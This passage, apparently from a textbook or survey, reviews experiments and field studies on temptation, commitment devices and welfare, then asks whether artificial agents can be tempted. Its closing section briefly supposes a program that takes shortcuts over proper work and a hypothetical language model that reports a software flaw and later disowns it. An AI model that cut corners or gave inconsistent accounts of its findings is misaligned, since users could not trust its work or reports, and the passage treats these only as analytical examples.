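A fully naive agent sees no need for commitment, while a partly naive one may want some but choose too little. Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 10 later, and β, the weight the agent puts on later benefits, is 0.5. When it is time to do the task, the benefit feels like 5, so the agent skips it unless skipping carries an immediate fine of at least 1. In advance, the agent sets the smallest fine it thinks will work, perhaps because it might fall ill and have to pay. If it overestimates β, it sets the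 fine below 1 and then skips the task anyway.

| β̂ | Fine the agent sets | What happens | Result by u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Does the task | 4 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | Skips it and pays | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | None | Skips it | 0 |
| 1 | None | Skips it | 0 |

The agent with a β̂ of 0.55 is nearly right about itself but does worst of all. An observer who took demand for commitment as a sign of self-knowledge would rank it above the last two agents, even though they don't pay a fine. An agent that pays no fine is not necessarily naive, since a sophisticated agent may find commitment itself too hard to accept.

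## What have experiments and field studies found?

The earlier sections assume that the observer knows how an agent ranks menus. In practice, the observer has to ask, and people answer carefully only if the answer affects what they get. But if everyone gets their favourite menu, people who want the burger removed never face one, and the observer never learns whether they would have eaten it.

### Asking people to rank menus

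Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, solved this problem by assigning menus partly at random. Subjects ranked three menus, then had a 50 percent chance of getting the longest one regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, they had a 50 percent chance of getting their first choice, 30 percent their second and 20 percent their third. As a result, some subjects who wanted an option removed still faced it.

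A subject who swaps her first two choices shifts a tenth of the total probability from the menu she prefers to one she likes less, so she has a small incentive to rank them truthfully. If she is indifferent between the two, she loses nothing by ranking either one first, and an observer may mistake her indifference for a wish for commitment.

Asking people to pay for a menu can distinguish a strict preference from indifference. Toussaert showed subjects a list of eight amounts from 1 to 50 cents and asked, for each, whether they would pay it to replace their second-choice menu with their first, and their third with their second. Some subjects were asked about minutes of extra unpaid work instead, in case people give up time more readily than money, but this made no significant difference. The method probably misses some strict preferences, since someone who would quite like a shorter menu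 may still think it silly to pay for one. Half of the subjects gave payments that were inconsistent with their ranking at least once.

A third method is to ask people what they expect to choose. Paying someone for a correct forecast of her own behaviour gives her a reason to make it come true, so Toussaert paid subjects $2 for correctly guessing the choice of another subject with the same ranking. She also asked them, without payment, how likely they were to give in themselves. Excluding those who were unsure, the two answers matched for about 90 percent of subjects.

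None of these methods removes noise. There are 13 ways to rank three menus, counting ties, so someone who ranks them at random has a 7.7 percent chance of picking any given ranking. In some designs, random answers look like a wish for commitment far more often than that. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) examines why people sometimes choose a mixture of two lotteries over either one, which an expected-utility agent never strictly prefers. A real taste for mixtures would be a problem for Toussaert's method, which assigns menus by lottery and so relies on independence. Fewer than 15 percent of Adeney's observations fit such a taste, while about 75 percent fit choices that vary at random. This gives some support for relying on independence, but noise remains a concern.

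Lotteries may also weaken the temptation itself. Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when the consequence of a decision was certain as well as immediate. An experiment that carries out only some decisions could therefore understate how tempted people are.

Finally, subjects may try to please the experimenter. Asking to have a temptation removed looks responsible, and a subject may guess that the study is about responsibility. Toussaert gave her menus neutral names such as "Pre-Select No Learning" to avoid hinting at an answer. Charging for commitment helps too, but only if looking responsible is worth less to the subject than the few cents at stake.

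### A story worth two dollars

Toussaert needed a temptation that people would think they should avoid and could not get as soon as they left the laboratory, so she used gossip. Her 120 subjects at New York University each spent ten minutes writing by hand about an incredible or strange event in their lives. An assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter then opened the envelope containing it in front of everyone and looked surprised.

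Subjects watched a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments, a prompt appeared and they had to give the last number they had seen, earning $2 for each correct answer. They expected to do this for up to an hour, but the task ended after 45 minutes. Anyone who read the story during the task could be paid for only four of the five prompts, which the computer picked at random. Subjects earned $18.70 on average, including a $10 fee for showing up.

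The three menus were these:

- "Without" removed the story and paid for all five prompts.
- "With" guaranteed the story and paid for four.
- "Choice" let the subject decide during the task whether to read it.

The table gives the share of subjects with each ranking. The last column counts a strict preference as a tie if the subject wouldn't pay for it, and a tie as a strict preference if she would.

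| Ranking, best to worst | As stated | Adjusted for payments |
|---|---|---|
| Without, choice, with | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| Without, then choice and with tied | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Without, with, choice | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Without and choice tied, then with | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Choice, without, with | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Choice, with, without | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Choice, then without and with tied | 5.8% | In "other" |
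| With, choice, without | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All tied | In "other" | 9.2% |
| Other | 7.5% | 5.8% |

Subjects in the first row rank the menus the way Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control dieter ranks {salad}, {salad, fish} and {fish}, in that order. They made up between a quarter and a third of the sample, three to four times the share that random ranking would produce. They also expected to resist reading the story, since only one of the 43 who stated this ranking guessed that someone like her would read it.

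They were right about themselves. Chance gave the "choice" menu to 87 subjects, of whom 16 read the story. Of the 27 with the self-control ranking, one did, compared with 25 percent of the others. (After the adjustment for payments, the figures are one in 16 and 21 percent, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.)

Pure present bias, with or without self-knowledge, accounts for very few of these subjects. A Strotz agent who knows that she will read the story gains nothing from having the choice, so she ranks "choice" equal to "with". Only three people did so, fewer than random ranking would produce. A fully naive Strotz agent expects not to read the story, so she ranks "choice" equal to "without", but then reads it. After the adjustment for payments, 28 subjects with that ranking faced the choice, and three of them read the story.

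Present bias might explain more in other settings. Toussaert's experiment took place within two hours, the cost of reading the story was obvious, and participants had no other distractions in the laboratory. Toussaert suggests that models of present bias may suit settings with long delays and more surprises, where people have more time to change their minds.

### Effort, or fear of giving in?

Ruling out the simplest Strotz agent does not rule out the random Strotz agent, who never resists temptation but doesn't know in advance how strong it will be. Dekel and Lipman proved that she can rank menus exactly as the self-control agent does, so the two can be told apart only by what they later choose from a menu.

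Only one of 27 people read the story, but this isn't strong evidence for self-control because the stakes were small. Subjects answered 79 percent of prompts correctly, so reading the story cost them about $1.57 on average. The 43 people with the self-control ranking would pay an average of 14 cents to remove it. Someone who cared only about her earnings would pay that much if she thought she had a 9 percent chance of reading it. The observed rate was about 4 percent, but with so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 19 percent. The averages therefore fit both a person who exerts self-control and one who cares only about her earnings.

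Toussaert's better evidence comes from comparing these 43 people with each other. Under the random Strotz model, people should pay more to remove the story if they think they are more likely to read it, whereas under the self-control model, they should pay more if the story attracts them more.

- Those who said they were interested in the story would pay 20 cents on average, and the rest 7 cents.
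- Those who admitted some chance of reading it would pay 13 cents, and those who called it very unlikely 15 cents.

Once Toussaert controlled for interest in the story, the people most confident of resisting it would pay the most for commitment. This favours self-control as the explanation, though not decisively, because 40 of the 43 said they were very or quite unlikely to read the story. With so little variation, a modest effect of fear of giving in would be hard to detect.

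She also checked whether resisting the story hurt subjects' work. Among subjects without access to the story, 52 percent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 percent of those who could choose to read it. Part of this gap could arise because people who ranked the menu without the story first were more likely to get it and also tended to do better. After she allowed for that, the gap was still about 19 percentage points, but only marginally significant.

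If the gap is real, the results are harder to interpret, because a subject could want the story removed just because it would distract her and cost her money, even if she didn't mind the effort of ignoring it. The axioms don't separate this reason from a dislike of that effort, since either one makes doing the task worth less when the story is available.

### How often set betweenness fails

Set betweenness requires the menu "choice" to rank no higher than the better of the other two menus and no lower than the worse. Even in Toussaert's experiment, which was designed to produce temptation and little else, at least 49 of the 120 subjects (41 percent) violated this axiom in their stated rankings. After adjusting for payments, at least 30 subjects (25 percent) still did.

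Most of the violations came from people who ranked "choice" first. Some may have been unsure what they would want, as in Kreps's theory, but that doesn't explain the largest group, the 25 who ranked "without" second. Only three of them guessed that someone like them would read the story, and two of the 21 who faced the choice read it. Under the sophistication axiom, an agent must at least sometimes choose an option that improves a menu. These people may have liked having a say, and one subject wrote that she wanted "some choice and effect" on which menu she got. Or they may not have cared much, since only ten of the 25 would pay anything for the choice.

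Eight people violated the axiom in the other direction. They would rather not read the story, but would rather read it for certain than have to decide whether to. Five of the eight would pay to avoid deciding. Toussaert follows Kopylov in calling this guilt. Regret, as Sarver models it, produces the same ranking, and so does being unable to avoid thinking about the choice.

Her method could not test every axiom. Subjects had to number the menus, so their rankings could not contain cycles, and she assumed independence and continuity.

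In a field study, Toussaert (2019) asked people in a weight-loss challenge to rank lunch reimbursement plans that covered different ranges of food. Many wanted the plan to exclude unhealthy food, even though a plan that covers burgers doesn't oblige anyone to buy one. Toussaert did not observe what they ate, so unlike the story experiment, the study can't show whether they would have resisted temptation. The participants had also signed up to lose weight, so they were unusually likely to know about their temptations and to want help with them.

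### People who want to keep their options

Dean and McNeill designed an experiment around uncertainty about effort. Dean describes it in his 2022 lecture slides, *Temptation and Self Control*. Subjects did sums for pay under one of three contracts:

- the low contract paid 20 cents for 20 or more sums;
- the high contract paid 40 cents for 50 or more, and nothing for fewer;
- the flexible contract paid 20 cents for 20 and 40 cents for 50.

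Each contract is a menu of amounts of work and the pay for each, and the flexible contract combines the other two. Someone who plans to do 50 sums but fears she will stop at 20 should prefer the high contract, which pays nothing if she stops at 20.

Hardly anyone did. Of 124 subjects, 35 percent strictly preferred flexibility, 32 percent ranked the flexible contract level with the better of the other two, and 19 percent were indifferent among all three. Only 6 percent wanted commitment. If subjects had picked at random among rankings without cycles, 42 percent would have seemed to want it. The remaining 9 percent had cycles, which Dean and McNeill could detect because they asked about the contracts two at a time. (Their 2014 abstract puts the share who wanted flexibility higher, at 48 percent.)

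Subjects also tended to use the options they had paid for. Among those who strictly preferred the flexible contract to the high one, 37 percent did the low number of sums, compared with 9 percent of the rest. But some subjects used an option they had not been willing to pay for. Of the 53 who did not strictly prefer the flexible contract to the low one, 42 percent still did the high number of sums. Indifference explains part of this. When Dean and McNeill added randomness to the contracts, more people wanted flexibility, as expected if uncertainty is why people want it.

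Someone who plans to wait for a larger payment but then takes a smaller, earlier one may have dynamically inconsistent preferences, or something unforeseen may have happened. She would want the early option removed in advance only if her preferences were inconsistent.

Casari (2009), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment*, used this difference to test the two explanations with real delayed payments. Casari defines a preference for commitment as willingness to bear a cost to shrink a later set of choices, and a preference for flexibility as willingness to do so to enlarge it. The experiment found widespread commitment, and Casari concludes that preferences explain the reversals better than uncertainty does. This finding does not necessarily conflict with Dean and McNeill's, because a person can be tempted by early money but merely unsure how many sums she will feel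 like doing.

### Commitment with real money

In field studies, researchers mostly offer people a commitment and count how many accept. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered customers a savings account with restricted access to their money. According to a table in Dean's slides, 28 percent took it.

The table lists 21 studies in which people could remove their own options. Take-up averages 45 percent but ranges from under 10 percent to 93 percent. The decisions also differ greatly, since some subjects were locking away their savings and others were restricting what they would do in an hour at a university. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many people want commitment in general.

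Demand for commitment also depends on its price. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) on unpleasant work, in which 59 percent of subjects preferred commitment when it was free and almost nobody did at a price of 25 cents. Those who took the free commitment were more likely to show present bias in how they scheduled their work, so the free choice carried some information even though the preference behind it was weak.

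Kaur and colleagues offered a harsher commitment in *Self Control at Work* (2015), an eight-month study of 102 data-entry workers in Mysore, India. The workers earned a piece rate, paid weekly. In some weeks, each could choose a daily target, and missing it would halve her pay for that day's output. Choosing a target could never raise her pay for a given amount of work, so a worker who trusts her later self should refuse.

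Workers chose a target on 36 percent of the days they attended. Having the option raised output by about 120 fields a day, or roughly 2 percent, while high targets that the researchers imposed raised it by 334. The workers whose output rose most as payday approached were more likely to choose targets, gained more from them, and chose them more often with experience, as one would expect if they were learning about their own temptation.

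The pattern of work fits the usual model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, less well. Output rose gradually over the week, but under this model it should be nearly flat until payday and then jump, because payday is the only day when the pay is immediate. Dean notes both this pattern and the size of the effect as difficulties.

Outside such studies, formal commitment devices are rare. Dean observes that behavioural economists created most of them, and counts 424,000 commitments on stickK, one of the larger commitment websites. DellaVigna and Malmendier showed that people who buy gym memberships often just expect to exercise more than they do, so the popularity of memberships need not reflect a demand for commitment.

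### Restricting someone else's lunch

A person who restricts her own menu tries to do so before she is tempted. In *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism*, Krawczyk and Woźny question how well the choice of a menu can be separated from temptation when people choose from the menu minutes later. They therefore asked how people react when someone else restricts their menu at the moment of temptation.

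The 199 subjects came for a free lunch in Warsaw. The dishes were a burger, which people in an earlier survey had rated more tempting, and turkey, which they had rated much healthier. Each subject chose one of three menus for another participant: burger only, turkey only, or a choice of the two. Each also had 5 zloty, about a euro, and decided, for each possible menu, how much to give the person who had chosen it for her. The experimenters tripled the gift. The subjects could also commit themselves to a dish at a later session.

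A Strotz agent who is about to eat wants the burger now, so she should resent anyone who takes it off the menu, whereas a self-control agent should be grateful because she no longer has to resist it. If people give more to those who please them, their gifts to the person who removed the burger show which kind of agent they are.

On average, subjects valued the free choice most, but some valued one of the restricted menus more. When setting another person's menu, two-thirds let that person choose, 20 percent imposed the turkey and 13 percent imposed the burger. About 21 percent committed themselves to a dish for the later session. About half of those who committed themselves also restricted someone else's menu, compared with just over a quarter of those who did not. People who restricted others valued a free choice 1 zloty less than their favourite restricted menu, while people who left others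 free valued it about half a zloty more.

Krawczyk and Woźny take this as support for costly self-control over dynamic inconsistency, but their interpretation has some weaknesses. More than a third of those who restricted another person's menu imposed the burger, which is an odd way to protect someone from temptation. Some people may dislike choice, both for themselves and for others. Committing to a dish was also free, so people who already knew what they wanted had no reason not to commit. To check this last possibility, Krawczyk and Woźny controlled for how sure subjects were of their own choice, and the link between restricting oneself and restricting others remained. Hunger did not affect the demand for commitment, which also counts slightly against an explanation based on temptation.

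Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people choose for others as they choose for themselves. Krawczyk and Woźny describe one by Le Lec and Tarroux (2015), in which subjects compared menus of websites to visit during the session. Subjects typically wanted websites they didn't like removed from their own menus, but most offered a longer menu to another participant whose preferences they knew, even when the extra websites were no better than that person's favourite. Regret or the effort of choosing may explain why subjects preferred shorter menus for themselves better than self-control does, since an unwanted website is not an obvious temptation. But these subjects did choose between menus, unlike the customers in Iyengar and Lepper's jam study.

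*Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* reports five experiments in which people did the opposite, choosing a harsh contract more often for others than for themselves because they believed it would work better on others. The contracts punished failure, in the harshest case by sending the person's money to a cause she opposes. So people may give others more freedom than themselves over websites but less over self-improvement. In a third design, Uhl (2013) found that similar proportions of people imposed an early-morning commitment on themselves and on others, but they were not the same people.

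A person's preferences over menus for others are therefore a poor guide to her own temptations. She may respect other people's freedom more than her own, or expect penalties to work better on them than on her.

### Who wants commitment?

The share of people who wanted a smaller menu differed widely between the two experiments that measured menu rankings most carefully. It was 45 percent in Toussaert's, counting everyone who ranked "without" above both other menus, and 6 percent in Dean and McNeill's. The designs explain much of the gap. Toussaert took great care to create a temptation and kept everything else predictable. Dean and McNeill left people unsure how tired or bored they would be, and people don't crave doing 20 sums instead of 50. Neither figure measures how common the wish for commitment is in ordinary life.

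A more important conflict is over who wants commitment. On the simplest account, people with the worst self-control should want it most. The workers Kaur and colleagues studied fit this account. Toussaert notes that Ashraf and colleagues and Augenblick and colleagues also found that more inconsistent people tended to want commitment more, though the relationship was usually fairly weak.

Several other studies found the reverse. Toussaert cites food experiments by Sadoff and colleagues, in Chicago and then Los Angeles, in which the people who committed to their advance choices had been less likely to switch to unhealthy food earlier. She also cites a workplace study in which those who signed up for a commitment to exercise already went to the gym often. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, analysed 3,666 lunch choices at a college canteen. They found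 no inconsistency over time at the level of whole meals, and the people who took up a commitment device were those who exerted self-control.

Several models can produce that pattern. People who would resist temptation may pay to avoid the effort of resisting, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Those who would give in may find it too hard to commit, as in Noor's, or may not know that they need to. We can't distinguish these explanations from take-up alone. Some people also accept commitments by mistake, as Carrera, Royer and colleagues found in a gym study, *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019).

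Toussaert's design could separate the reasons people turn down commitment, because it records what they want, what they expect and what they do when they don't get what they want. But the field studies with larger temptations usually lack at least one of these measures. For example, the Philippine savers who turned down the locked account may have been confident, naive, worried about emergencies or already too tempted by the money, and a count of who signed up doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

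## Which ranking should count for welfare?

The self-control dieter eats salad whether the menu is {salad, fish} or {salad}. An observer who judged her welfare by her meals would see no gain from removing the fish. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, removing it raises her utility from 3 to 4 because she no longer has to resist it. Whether that is a real gain in welfare affects which policies are worthwhile, since a tax can change what people eat without removing the tempting options from the menu.

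### Four ways to judge a change

Gul and Pesendorfer judge a change by the earlier ranking of menus. In their account the dieter's preferences never change, so we don't have to weigh a lunchtime self's losses against a morning self's gains. If she would rather not have the fish on the menu, she is better off without it.

They contrast this with a criterion they attribute to Strotz's model, under which a change is clearly an improvement only if every temporal self gains. This criterion avoids having to choose between the morning self and the lunchtime self, but it also means that removing an option can never be a clear improvement. Removing an option that a Strotz agent would not have chosen changes nothing for any self, while removing one she would have chosen takes away what her later self most wanted.

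In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) count one option as better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the setting. Suppose an agent with a β of 1/2 can have 6 on day 10 or some other reward on day 11. In advance, it would wait for anything above 6, but on day 10 it would wait only for more than 12. Waiting is therefore better if the later reward is above 12 and worse if it is below 6. Between 6 and 12, the criterion doesn't rank the two options. Bernheim and Rangel also let an analyst discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options. The criterion can then rank more pairs of options, provided people can agree on which choices to discard.

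Much of the work on present bias takes the long-run view, judging the agent's welfare as if β were 1. This is the agent's own ranking except when the early reward is available immediately. Carrera and colleagues, who use this criterion, call it common but "not uncontroversial".

The table applies the four criteria to the self-control dieter, who resists the fish but gives in to the burger. The last three rows measure her welfare by what she eats.

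| Criterion | Fish removed from {salad, fish} | Burger removed from {salad, burger} |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier menu ranking | Gain of 1 | Gain of 3 |
| Every temporal self | No gain | No clear gain, because the lunchtime self loses |
| Choices that never conflict | No gain | No verdict |
| Long-run view | No gain | Gain of 3 |

The first and last criteria give the same answer about the burger but not about the fish, because the usual models of present bias leave out the effort of resisting. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives a different answer about the fish if we treat menus rather than meals as the options. She picks {salad} over {salad, fish} in the morning, so by this criterion losing the fish makes her better off, unless she makes the opposite choice in some other setting.

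### When the earlier choice looks worse

Lipman and Pesendorfer describe people who give money when they meet a beggar but cross the street to avoid meeting one. To fit such people into the self-control model, they make v more altruistic than u, so that the unwanted pressure is to be generous. They apply this to the people who took $9 and left rather than divide $10 with a stranger. Two of the 11 who left had intended to give nothing, so they gave up a dollar only to avoid that pressure.

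If the earlier ranking counts for welfare, taking away these people's chance to give makes them better off. Someone who would have split the money evenly out of shame gains $4 by leaving with $9, and the stranger loses $5.

A defender of the earlier ranking can reply that welfare and virtue differ. Avoiding a beggar may make someone's day better, and the harm to the beggar should be counted separately. Likewise, a physician who wants an experimental treatment excluded because she fears hindsight may be better off without it, even though her patients are not. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that the earlier ranking reflects what a person thinks she ought to do. The diet example can't show whether the ranking measures that or her welfare, because salad is both what she thinks she ought to eat and what she would be happiest to have eaten.

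The earlier ranking can also be a poor guide to the agent's own interests. A fully naive dieter is indifferent in the morning between {salad} and {salad, burger}, so her ranking implies that removing the burger would not help her, even though she will eat it. Noor's smoker refuses a commitment because tomorrow's cigarettes already tempt her. If we measured her welfare by that refusal, we would be treating temptation as judgement. The earlier ranking is a suitable criterion only if the agent is calm and well informed when she ranks the menus.

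### Is "normative" an assumption or a finding?

Noor infers a ranking from the agent's distant choices and calls it the agent's "normative preference", meaning its view of what it should choose. He presents the connection between distance and this preference as a hypothesis. To support it, he points to other uses of distance, such as John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it.

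Some of this can be tested, since repeated reversals as the delay grows would contradict Noor's axioms. But no set of choices could show that the distant ranking has more authority than the immediate one. Someone might accept all the axioms and still think that people choose salad for next month because they don't feel the hunger they will have then.

Gul and Pesendorfer face the same problem with an agent who always gives in, because that agent's behaviour fits constant and changing tastes equally well. Removing the burger is a clear improvement in their account but never in Strotz's. This difference can only come from the decision to describe the agent's tastes as constant.

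An experimenter can at least find out how much the dieter who resists would pay to have the fish taken off the menu. Economists would have to assume that she is better off when she gets what she pays for, as they do for most purchases. An experiment at a gym gives a reason to doubt that assumption for commitments.

### Commitments to exercise more, and less

In a 2022 study, Carrera and colleagues recruited 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, asked them questions online and then recorded their visits for four weeks. One question offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went to the gym at least 12 times. Others set the threshold at 8 or 16 visits. A member who trusts her later self gains nothing from the condition, but 64 percent accepted it for 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16.

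The researchers also offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if the member stayed below the threshold. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. Nearly half of those who committed to going at least 12 times also committed to going at most 11 times, and people who accepted one kind of contract were more likely than others to accept the other. A desire for self-control cannot explain why someone would want both.

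Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth to them, and that some may like saying yes to an offer. When few people want a contract, random mistakes increase the share who accept it. If 5 percent want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly, then 4.5 percent accept it on purpose and 9.5 percent by mistake, so 14 percent accept in all.

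They checked several other explanations.

- Members did not mix up the two kinds of contract. Those who expected to go often thought themselves more likely to succeed under the first kind and less likely under the second.
- Inattention explains little, since leaving out everyone who failed a check lowers the share choosing "fewer visits" from 31 to 30 percent.
- Members who expected to go well above the limit were nearly as likely as others to accept a contract to stay below it, so most were not just accepting a condition they would have met anyway.

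The researchers also measured awareness of self-control problems by asking members what they would pay for a reward per visit. With a reward of $1, members expected to make 12.92 visits, which would earn them $12.92, but they would pay an average of $18.30 for the reward. The extra $5.38 suggests that they valued being motivated to visit more often. Leaving out this first dollar, which may partly reflect a liking for any incentive, the researchers estimate that members valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78.

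This measure was only weakly related to whether members accepted commitments. Some members saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their own attendance. This made them value the push more but made them less likely to commit to going more often, presumably because they realised they might fail.

### What the contracts did to welfare

Without incentives, members forecast 11.5 visits and made 7.2. From these and other data, Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55, while members believed theirs to be 0.84. The researchers put the later benefit of a visit at $9.66. Judged by the long-run view, members who accepted the contracts for 8, 12 and 16 visits lost an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 respectively.

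A rough calculation for the 12-visit contract shows why. Members who wanted the contract and got it made 3.51 more visits. Without it, they would have skipped these visits because the effort felt greater than 0.55 × $9.66, or about $5.30. Each extra visit therefore gained them at most about $4.40, or $15 in total. But 35 percent of those who took up the contract missed the target and lost $80, which is an average loss of $28 across everyone who took it up.

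In a 2020 draft, Carrera and colleagues point to timing as a further cause. Early in the four weeks, members put off going. To avoid losing the money, they then went too often near the end.

Someone else can use the lost $80. Counting this, the researchers estimate that the contracts brought modest social gains. Paying everyone a fixed amount per visit, large enough to raise attendance by the same amount, would have brought much larger gains.

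These estimates depend on the long-run view and on a model without self-control costs. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's criterion, a member who understood the contract and chose it was better off with it. Adding self-control costs to the model would not necessarily make the contracts look better. If only immediate pleasures tempt her, a penalty weeks away leaves the sofa just as tempting, and she has to resist it more often. The estimates also use the health benefits that members perceive, so if members underestimate those benefits, the estimates understate the value of exercise.

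Two other studies support the same conclusion. John, in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income savers in the Philippines an account that let them choose their own savings plan and the penalty for defaulting. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money, perhaps because they had chosen penalties too small to stop them. Bai, Handel and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, offered people with high blood pressure in rural India contracts that committed them to seeing a doctor. Many paid for a contract and then didn't go, and the contracts had no effect on visits or health.

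Results elsewhere are more favourable. Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues (2023), in *Put a Bet on It*, found that offering members of a Stockholm gym contracts with money at stake raised monthly visits and helped them meet their goals. But the American contracts raised attendance too, so more visits don't prove that members gained. People's experience with the contracts may be a better reason for optimism. Carrera and colleagues note that among the Indian data-entry workers, accepting a commitment was correlated with signs of time inconsistency only after the workers had used the contracts repeatedly. People may therefore make more mistakes with one-off offers than with familiar ones.

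### Bans, taxes and voluntary commitment

Suppose a town has both tempted dieters and people who love burgers. For the dieters, u and v are as before. Nothing tempts the burger lovers, who value a burger at 8 and a salad at 4. Let a dollar be worth 1 to everyone, and suppose a tax lowers both u and v by its amount. The table shows what lunch is worth when restaurants serve both salad and burgers.

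| Person | No policy | Ban on burgers | Tax of $1.50 on burgers | Option of a salad-only restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated dieter | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Naive dieter | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Burger lover | 8 | 4 | 6.5, plus any refund | 8 |

The tax is enough to make the dieters order salad, but the burger still tempts them. Resisting it lowers their utility by 2.5, so they gain only 0.5. If we count only what they eat, they gain 3 from the tax, as much as from a ban. On this long-run view, there is little reason to prefer a ban, especially as the town can refund the tax. There is more reason if we also count the utility lost in resisting temptation, though a ban then helps the town on balance only if there are more than four dieters for every three burger lovers.

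A voluntary commitment gives sophisticated dieters everything a ban would, without making burger lovers worse off. But it does not help naive dieters, or people who find it too hard to commit. The gym experiment also gives reason to doubt that those who need commitment most will choose it. When the researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random, members who had not wanted it increased their visits by 4.04, compared with 3.51 for those who had.

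One person's needs may also vary from day to day. Suppose a gym visit brings a later benefit of $8, and the effort is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $10. Ideally, a member would go whenever the effort costs less than $8. With a β of 0.8, she goes only when it costs less than $6.40. The table shows each policy's average daily effect, judged by the long-run view and assuming that any subsidy arrives later and a flat tax funds it.

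| Policy | Member with a β of 0.8 | Member without present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Binding contract to go | Loses 7 cents | Loses 20 cents |
| Subsidy of $1 a visit | Gains 10 cents | Loses 5 cents |
| Subsidy of $2 a visit | Gains 13 cents | Loses 20 cents |

The contract makes the first member go even on days when she has a good reason to stay at home, and this outweighs its benefits. A ban on staying at home would do the same. A minimum savings rule avoids part of this problem by leaving some choices open. A subsidy leaves every choice open and, like the subsidy on capital, doesn't require anyone to accept a smaller menu.

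The $2 subsidy corrects the first member's bias exactly, but it also makes the second member go when she shouldn't. With equal numbers of each, the smaller subsidy is better, because it gets the first member to make the visits she gains most from, while the second member's extra visits are worth only slightly less than the effort they take.

In their 2020 draft, Carrera and colleagues estimated the best subsidy for their gym at $7.54 a visit. This is more than the $4.39 of later benefit that the average member ignores when deciding whether to go, because present bias also makes members discount a subsidy paid later. At a β of 0.55, about $8 paid later adds $4.39 to the appeal of going today.

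## Can an artificial agent be tempted in this sense?

The models of temptation describe how an agent ranks menus and what it later chooses from them, so they can apply to a computer program as well as to a dieter. An artificial agent is tempted in this sense if it meets three conditions:

- It ranks menus by a stable criterion.
- Its later choices depart from that criterion, or an option that it refuses still makes it worse off.
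- It foresees this when it ranks the menus.

An agent without foresight may still give in, but its menu ranking looks like that of an untempted agent, as a naive dieter's does.

A program that meets all three conditions is easy to design. Suppose a fast routine proposes actions, and a slow routine can overrule it by using computing time worth 2. Doing a job properly is worth 10. A shortcut is worth 1, and the fast routine proposes it whenever it is available. With both options, the program overrules the shortcut and gets 8. Without the shortcut, it gets 10. If it predicts this, it ranks {proper job} first, {proper job, shortcut} second and {shortcut} last, just as the self-control dieter ranks {salad}, {salad, fish} and {fish}. Resisting the shortcut uses computing time but does not require the program to feel anything.

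### Is "temptation" the right word?

Some people will object that temptation involves inner conflict, and that the word is misleading where there is none. For example, many learning programs sometimes choose at random to explore. Suppose a program does this a tenth of the time, and its two options are worth 4 and 1. The menu of both is worth (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 2.5) = 3.85, so the program would prefer a menu with only the better option, which is worth 4. It meets all three conditions and fits the random Strotz model, but its bad choices seem more like a clumsy person's mistakes than a dieter's lapses.

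But a Strotz dieter need not feel torn either, since at lunchtime she wants the burger and orders it. If temptation requires conflict at the moment of choice, she isn't tempted, and most of the work that followed Strotz is misnamed. The objection is stronger for welfare. Many people would accept that a dieter is better off if she doesn't have to struggle with a burger, but a program that saves computing time hasn't obviously gained anything that matters morally.

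An observer may also see a conflict where there is none. Philosophers call acting or believing against one's own better judgement akrasia. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model that reports a flaw in a piece of software and then, when given a different prompt, denies that its analysis justifies the report. The two prompts may be enough to explain the two answers, and neither answer has to express a belief. The same applies to a model that condemns a shortcut in one conversation and takes it in another.

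### Agents with inconsistent discounting

A program that maximises one fixed utility function with consistent discounting is not tempted, because its later choices are the ones it would have made in advance and refusing an option costs it nothing. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which discounting is consistent when an agent's weights may change with its age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. Its plans never change, whatever environment it is in, exactly when for every k there is a constant α(k) such that

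d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for all t from k onwards.

If the agent's weights at time k are its original weights multiplied by the same positive number, it still ranks plans as it did originally. An agent that weighs all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignores later ones meets this condition, but an agent that always looks two steps ahead does not.

Suppose the two-step agent can stop at step t and collect t/(t + 1), or go on. At the first step it could collect 1/2, but it goes on because it plans to stop at the second step for 2/3. At the second step it sees 3/4 ahead and goes on again. The same happens at every later step, so it never stops and gets nothing. By contrast, an agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 stops at the third step, as it planned from the start.

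The two-step agent is naive. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows how its weights will change. At the first step, it can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take either 3 at the second step, or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. At the first step, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

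| Plan | Rewards | Value at the first step | Value at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then take the 3 early | 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

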